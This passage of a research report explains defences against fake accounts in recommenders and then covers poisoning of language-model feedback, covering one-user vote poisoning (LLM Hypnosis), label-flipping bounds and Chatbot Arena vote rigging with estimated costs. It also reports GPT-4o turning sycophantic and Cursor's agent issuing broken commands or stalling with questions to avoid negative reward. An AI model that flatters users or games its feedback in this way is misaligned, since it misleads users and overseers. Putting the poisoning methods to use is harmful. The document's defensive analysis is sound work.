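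3. Shrink the move so that, if it turns out to be wrong, the damage can't exceed the account's allowance.
4. Once Ana has rated the item, raise the allowance if the other account's rating improved the prediction, and lower it if the rating made the prediction worse.

The allowance is

c ÷ n + improvements so far − damage so far

where *n* is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate. No account can do more than *c* ÷ *n* of net damage, so *n* fakes can't do more than *c* between them, summed over all items.

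Suppose *n* is 300 and *c* is 3, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Let the error be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if Ana likes the item and 0 if not. The prediction is 0.5, and a new account's rating would raise it to 0.9. If Ana then disliked the item, the error would grow from 0.25 to 0.81, so the rating would have done 0.56 of damage. With an allowance of 0.01, the account can raise the prediction only to 0.51. If Ana likes the item, the account's allowance almost doubles. After seven correct guesses of this kind, it can move the eighth prediction to 0.9.

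Because allowances can grow this fast, honest newcomers soon gain influence. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the system ignores from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n* ÷ *c*). Raising *n* from 300 to 300 million in the example makes this bound only four times as large. They also proved that any method with the same guarantee must ignore about this much in the worst case, since an informed rater at first looks like someone guessing at random. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fakes, because doing so would require ignoring honest raters completely.

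The guarantee covers only the immediate change to a prediction. A fake rating can also distort how the recommender interprets later ratings, and Resnick and Sami left that problem open. The allowance also measures errors rather than money, so an account can earn it on items that nobody pays to promote and then use it on a paid promotion. Ana's predictions are then no worse overall, but the buyer still gets the promotion they paid for.

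### Counting votes by the links they cross

Tran, Min and colleagues, in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, avoid rewarding such behaviour by using only negative feedback. Their 2009 system, SumUp, limits votes by the trust links they have to cross:

1. Choose a trusted account, the collector, to count the votes on an item.
2. Give the collector *C* tickets, where *C* is roughly the number of honest votes it expects.
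3. Have the collector split the tickets evenly among the accounts it trusts. Each of them keeps one and splits the rest among accounts one step farther out, until the tickets run out.
4. Set the capacity of each link to one plus the number of tickets that crossed it.
5. Count a vote only if a path with spare capacity joins the voter to the collector. Each vote uses up one unit of capacity on every link in its path.

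If the collector has 100 tickets and trusts four accounts, each of those gets 25, keeps one and passes on 24. If each of the four trusts six others, those 24 accounts get four tickets each, keep one and pass one to each of three more accounts. The tickets have then reached 4 + 24 + 72 = 100 accounts. Every link beyond these accounts has a capacity of 1, so an attack edge there can carry only one vote, however many fake accounts the seller has behind it.

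SumUp can't know *C* in advance, so it starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number for as long as it collects more than half that many votes. In a well-connected network of *n* accounts, with attack edges in random places, the expected number of fake votes per attack edge is

1 + O((C ÷ n) × log C)

With 4,000 tickets in a network of 400,000 accounts, this comes to about 1.1 if the hidden constant is 1.

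Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on a copy of YouTube's social network with 446,000 accounts, to which they added 100 attack edges. SumUp let through about one fake vote per attack edge, compared with 30 under SybilLimit, and collected more than 90% of the honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted.

The limit fails if an attacker gets close to the collector. In one test, one of the collector's four links led directly to the attacker, who cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. SumUp responds to negative feedback by penalising every link on a fake vote's path, because an attacker can simply replace a penalised account. After the collector reported the fake votes on a single item, the attacker could cast only 97 votes.

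They also applied SumUp to old votes from Digg, a news site where users voted articles onto the front page, with Digg's founder as the collector. SumUp would have counted fewer than half of the votes on each of about 800 popular articles. In a random sample of 30 of these articles, 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. The most common warning sign, found in ten of the 30, was that many voters had registered on the day the article appeared. This is weak evidence, because new members with no followers fail SumUp's test whether they are fake or not. Digg's negative votes, which the calculation did not use, are better evidence. Articles with a smaller share of accepted votes received more negative votes after they reached the front page.

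### A median that starts from a default

Many items have no honest votes at all when the first fakes arrive, so a single fake can set the mean or the median to any value. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, solve this with a median that starts at a default score of zero and needs votes to move it. The item's score is the value of *z* that minimises

z² ÷ (2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

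where θₙ is the score that account *n* gave. The first term pulls *z* back towards zero. Each term in the sum pulls *z* towards one account's score, with the same force however extreme that score is. Unless *z* lands exactly on somebody's score, the two pulls balance when

z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z)

One account can change the result by at most *L*, and *F* accounts by at most *F* × *L*, even if nobody else votes. If *L* is very large, the formula gives the ordinary median.

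People also use rating scales differently, so comparing raw scores would favour items that lenient people happened to rate. Mehestan, the complete algorithm in *Robust Sparse Voting*, first stretches and shifts each account's scores to match those of others who rated the same items. It also limits each account's influence on this step, because an attacker could otherwise distort other people's scales.

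Making *L* smaller gives more protection but requires more voters. The guarantee that Mehestan recovers scores on which everyone agrees applies once each item has more than

(8 ÷ L) × (largest difference between true scores ÷ smallest difference)²

voters. For items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and an *L* of 0.1, that is 1,280 voters per item. The requirement is cautious. In simulations with only 150 honest voters, setting *L* to 0.1 made the results just slightly worse when there was no attack and noticeably better when there was one.

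Tournesol, an open-source platform where people score videos together, limits each account's influence and weights it by trust. *Solidago* (2022) describes the method. Some accounts start with a degree of trust, and users can vouch for one another. The system uses these starting values and vouches to compute trust scores, which it turns into voting rights for each user and item. It then puts people's scores on a common scale and aggregates them in a way that resists manipulation. An account with voting right *w* contributes the term w × |z − θₙ| to the formula above and can move an item's score by at most *w* × *L*.

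### Four hundred accounts score one item

Suppose people can score an item anywhere from −10 to 10. A hundred honest accounts give scores spread evenly between −6 and 2, averaging −2. Then 300 new fake accounts all give it 10. In the trust-weighted rows of the table, honest accounts have a weight of 1 and new accounts 0.02. *L* is 0.02.

| Method | 100 honest accounts | 100 honest and 300 fake | 300 fake only |
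|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Plain median | −2.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Trust-weighted mean | −2.0 | −1.3 | 10 |
| Median pulled towards zero, equal votes | −0.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Median pulled towards zero, trust-weighted | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The fakes' total weight is only 300 × 0.02 = 6, so they hardly move the trust-weighted mean when honest accounts have voted too. But if only the fakes have voted, their low weight cancels out when the mean divides their weighted scores by their total weight, and the item gets a perfect 10. The pull towards zero prevents this because it doesn't depend on who voted.

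Honest accounts alone would give a score of −2, but the same pull raises it to −0.7. With a thousand honest accounts instead of a hundred, the score would be −1.7, so the distortion matters most for items with few votes.

Manipulation is possible under either setting. To raise an unrated item by one point, a buyer needs 50 accounts if all votes are equal and 2,500 if new accounts have a weight of 0.02. At 6.7 euro cents per account, the cost rises from about €3 to €168. A seller who reuses the same accounts for many customers could charge each customer much less.

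### A few ratings the platform knows are right

Staff can also rate some items themselves and use those ratings as the trusted seed. This helps most when fake accounts outnumber honest ones, because agreeing with the majority is then no evidence that an account can be trusted.

Suppose the 400 accounts have each rated thousands of items. The 100 honest accounts mostly agree with one another, and so do the 300 fakes. The staff then only have to choose between two sets of answers. If one set is wrong about a share *d* of the items, the chance that *m* random checks find none of its errors is

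(1 − d)^m

If the fakes are wrong on 10% of items, 50 checks have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of accounts, so adding another 3,000 fakes to the group wouldn't give the staff any more work.

Fake accounts can pass random checks by rating nearly everything honestly. If they lie about one item in a thousand, 50 random checks will miss every lie 95% of the time. The staff would do better to check items on which the groups disagree, because each trusted rating then shows which group is right.

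This works for questions with a right answer, such as whether a file is corrupted. But two honest groups can disagree about a song, and staff can't prove either group wrong by rating the song themselves. Tran and colleagues therefore advise a collector who counts votes for everyone to give negative feedback only on objective matters.

### From votes to views and watch time

The methods above work best with deliberate votes. Resnick and Sami also count browsing and buying as ratings, but a recommender influences what people browse and buy. If a fake account pushes a video to the top of Ana's list and Ana clicks it because it is there, the account gains influence for a prediction it helped make true. If the video stays at the bottom, Ana never sees it and the prediction goes untested. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as future work. A platform could reduce it by judging predictions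 on what happens after the click, such as how long Ana watches.

SumUp could treat a view as a positive vote and count at most one per account, which would make looping a video pointless. But it cannot count viewers who have no account, and many account holders follow nobody and have no followers.

Views pose a different problem for Mehestan, which learns from the differences between the scores one person gives. A bare view has the same value for every video, and when all of an account's scores are equal, the algorithm sets them all to zero. A platform could instead use the share of each video that an account watched, which does vary. Fake accounts can play a video to the end as easily as give it a high score, but the limit of *L* per account would still apply.

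A platform can apply trust weights most directly when it trains a recommender, by multiplying each account's contribution to the training loss. In the simplified matrix factorisation model, 500 fake accounts raised a target video's predicted preference among a popular video's fans from 0.002 to 0.17. If the fakes have a weight of 0.02 and the fans have a weight of 1, the prediction becomes

41 × (5 + 500 × 0.02) ÷ (41 × (5 + 500 × 0.02) + 99,995) = 0.006

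Here, the many fans who never watched the target keep its score low, much as the default does in the median. This effect is weaker for a new video that few people have had a chance to see.

Weights don't help when the fake activity comes from trusted accounts. Malware can play videos through an account that its owner has used for years. Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove note in *Iolaus* that people can also buy ratings from otherwise legitimate users.

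### Newcomers, patient attackers and established groups

Giving new accounts a low weight limits the influence of real newcomers as well as fakes. Suppose a hundred fans of a local band join a platform and all give its song 10. With full weight, they would raise the song's score from 0 to 2 in the example. With a weight of 0.02, they would raise it to only 0.04, which nobody would notice. New communities lose the most because they have no established members whose votes would carry more weight.

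On Digg, about 84% of accounts were outside the main connected part of the network, mostly because nobody followed them. These accounts cast 12% of the votes. SumUp would have ignored most of those votes, so the people who cast them would have had little say in what appeared on the site.

Giving newcomers more weight sooner also helps sellers. If trust grows with age alone, a seller only has to wait. Suppose the 300 fakes in the example have reached a weight of 0.5. The trust-weighted mean then rises from −2 to 5.2, and the trust-weighted median with a default rises from −0.7 to 1.3. Requiring useful ratings to earn trust is better, since a seller then has to do some honest work for every account. The platform can also take away trust faster than accounts earn it, but honest people who make a few mistakes would suffer too.

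Established users gain power in less obvious ways. Whoever chooses the seeds decides whose friends count first, and people with many trusted links can use them to cast extra votes. SumUp keeps up to three incoming links for each account, but an honest person with three links casts only one vote. That person could cast three votes by creating two more accounts behind their own.

If accounts earn trust by agreeing with the majority, people with unusual tastes are at a disadvantage and have a reason to rate as they think others will. Calculating trust separately for each person avoids some of this, because a fan of obscure jazz can then have a lot of influence on what other jazz fans see and none on anyone else. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for users who must decide whether to interact with one another. The protocol guarantees a limit on the damage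 that each malicious user can do, and the limit holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups' preferences are incompatible.

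## Fake feedback to language models

Fake engagement can also affect language models, because companies train these models and decide which are best using records of how people use them.

The most familiar kind of recorded feedback to a language model is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update that April added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI also tests it on a small group of people and looks at which of two answers they choose.

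Code editors record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. Cursor, which makes one such editor, trains its Tab model on these decisions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data to train the next takes one and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

Votes also rank models on public leaderboards. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company shares some conversations with developers who want to improve their models, so activity on the site may influence training as well as rankings.

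### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user's votes could change a model's answers for everyone. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers but couldn't write the answers, so they prompted the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and rewarded the false one. Some of the false statements described an invented animal called a wag.

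In the main experiments, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them false. They then asked it to choose between a true and a false answer, without the attacker's instructions. For questions about invented things, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the type of prompt. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

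A model guessing between two options would be wrong half the time, so the 51% could mean that training had made the model unsure, not that it had learned the false claim. The result for financial news is stronger evidence.

Answers to open questions were harder to influence. The model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news even when 2,000 of 5,000 pieces of feedback were false. When 5,000 of 10,000 were false, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, since 200 false votes were enough to put the flaw in 60% of the model's programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to teach it something new.

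Most of these tests used KTO, a training method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% for questions with two options and 5% for open questions. This is much weaker than the KTO results, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 false votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share. But the ordinary feedback came from a general collection, and probably very little of it concerned the attacker's topic. If so, the contamination fraction was about 1% for the whole dataset but close to 100% for the topic, much like that of a new video with bought views. The share might have mattered if many honest people had voted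 on the same question.

The content of the other training data can matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned examples can even strengthen their effect. In its experiments, a model misbehaved on prompts containing the name Michael 74.6% of the time when a "teacher" model had written the clean examples, and 33.6% of the time when the original model had written them. The model was trained to imitate example answers, so the result may not apply to thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

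Nobody has shown that one user can do this to a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues trained small public models directly on the false votes, whereas a company might discard a hundred similar votes from one account. But their attacks hardly changed the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, so a company that checked only general ability would probably miss the damage.

### How many false comparisons are enough

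No single fraction of false comparisons is enough to change every model. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset to make the trained model behave in a chosen way. If the genuine comparisons already lead to that behaviour, the attacker needs none. Otherwise, for one common form of training on single answers, they prove that the attacker needs at most about

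(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) ÷ 0.28

false comparisons. Here *n* is the number of genuine comparisons, λ is a training setting, and ‖ω‖ measures how strongly the learned rewards must favour the attacker's behaviour. When *n* is large, this comes to about 7.2 × ‖ω‖ false comparisons for each genuine one. If ‖ω‖ is 0.1, false comparisons making up 42% of the final dataset would be enough.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so the attacker may need far fewer. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit, but it falls as the genuine dataset grows and eventually reaches zero. The theory therefore doesn't show that a large dataset protects a model. It suggests that DPO resists attack better than training with a separate reward model when the attacker wants behaviour very different from the starting model's.

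Their attacker knows all the data and can produce whatever pairs of answers the attack needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers a more realistic attacker, such as a dishonest paid rater, who can only reverse the labels on pairs that other people chose.

Experiments don't reveal a safe level of poisoned feedback. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model learns from human comparisons and then labels training data for a larger model. The larger model became steadily more harmful as the poisoned share of the human comparisons rose from 5% to 20%.

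### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Arena counts votes only while the models are anonymous, which should keep people from voting for their favourite. But in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could recognise a chosen model by its answers more than 95% of the time. Using about 1.7 million real votes, they simulated an attacker who votes for that model whenever it seems to appear.

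| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | False votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs many more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random, so the target rarely comes up. The 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth to first were 0.2% of all votes but 6% of the votes on that model. New models are probably the easiest to move in the ranking, since Arena (2026) can list one after as few as 1,000 votes.

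*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also use votes on comparisons that don't include the target model. Arena calculates all scores together, so a vote against a close rival can help the target. In the paper's simulations, 20,000 false votes of this kind raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared.

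Both teams worked offline and did not alter the real leaderboard. In January 2025, its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate it. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because carefully cast false votes would look much like real ones.

### What the operators did about it

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote, and a filter for answers that revealed a model's name. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* lists Sybil attacks as a concern and mentions plans for statistical checks.

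Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Requiring logins would add the price of the accounts. If each account could send 100 prompts, the 206,000 prompts needed to go from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. At 10 cents each, about the price of a phone verification for X in the Cambridge index, the accounts would cost $206.

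Rejecting repeated prompts looks much more effective. Huang and colleagues estimated that each new prompt would cost $2.20 to prepare, which comes to about $450,000 for the same attack. But Min and colleagues found that their classifier also worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so an attacker might avoid most of that cost.

Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising votes. Even when they dropped every vote against a model that should have won at least 70% of the time, their attack raised its target model six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes from people who disagree with the majority.

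Publishing votes involves a similar trade-off. The older policy promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could check the rankings. But in a smaller simulation by Min and colleagues, attackers who had past votes gained an average of five places, while those who knew only the public scores gained three.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest change to the votes that would put a different model first. In a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three votes or adding nine was enough. Thirty randomly chosen changes barely affected the overall ranking.

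An outsider can't choose which models to compare, so casting the nine votes would take a lot of work. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs. If the site picked pairs evenly and all nine votes had to be on the same pair, the attacker would need about 18,000 comparisons on average. Nine added votes could also change the leader when each went to the model with the higher score, as an honest vote usually would. The result therefore reflects a near tie at the top as well as a vulnerability to fraud. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to be clear beyond the margin of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

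*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, a gain of two or three places might therefore take up to 100,000 false votes.

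In another of their attacks, every vote can be honest. The attacker chooses questions that suit the target model and votes for whichever answer is better. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place through added comparisons in Hungarian. Looking for false votes wouldn't reveal the attack, because only the choice of questions is biased.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts, such as each language, equal weight. This would stop a large number of Hungarian prompts from dominating the ranking. But it would also give the few honest votes in a rare language much more influence, and a small number of false votes there could distort the ranking.

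They also considered developers who submit copies of other models that lose to the target but beat its rivals. This raised models by up to 15 places, or up to 45 when combined with chosen prompts. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from copies alone to eight places, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

### Sincere feedback that misleads

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

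OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Since several things changed at once, neither account shows how much the ratings contributed.

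Real people cast these votes from their own accounts because they liked the answers, and nothing OpenAI reported suggests that any of the votes were fake. Removing every bot would therefore not have solved the problem. The mistake was to treat a vote for a pleasing answer as evidence that the answer was good for the person.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. A trial that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training can share its bias. Bias from sincere feedback like this affects answers on many subjects, while an attacker usually wants to promote something specific. A false claim about one obscure subject might get past both the experts and the trial because few people would ask about it.

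A model can also learn to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, on user interactions and releases a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev. The users were honest in these cases too, but some versions learned to issue broken commands that escaped a negative reward, or to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

### Which defences transfer from video recommendation

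Chatbots probably receive far fewer votes than YouTube receives views, but each vote can have a wider effect. A fake view mainly affects one video and those related to it, while a vote on one answer changes weights that the model uses for all its answers.

Chatbots also tend to change more slowly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it tests new versions with automated checks, expert trials and small groups of users. The slower pace gives it time to remove false votes before training. Cursor has only hours to do this, so it is closer to YouTube in this respect.

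Limits on each account's influence should transfer well to language model feedback. If a company counted only one vote per account on each claim, the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* would need 200 accounts to cast 200 votes. The accounts would cost only $20 at 10 cents each, but lockstep detection is designed to find groups of accounts that all promote the same claim. To apply this limit, the company would have to recognise when differently worded prompts concern the same claim. It could also exclude votes on answers dictated by the prompt, because such votes are poor evidence of what people want.

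Trust weights could work better for language model feedback than for videos, because many answers are factual and staff can check whether an account rewards true ones. Training methods that drop surprising labels work poorly on this feedback, for the same reason that they miss coordinated fake views.

Correcting the record after training helps least because the company still has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, as with a recommender. OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. A leaderboard is easier to repair because its operator can delete the fake votes and recalculate the scores. But developers also test unreleased models on Arena to help decide which version to release, and they may choose before the ranking is corrected.
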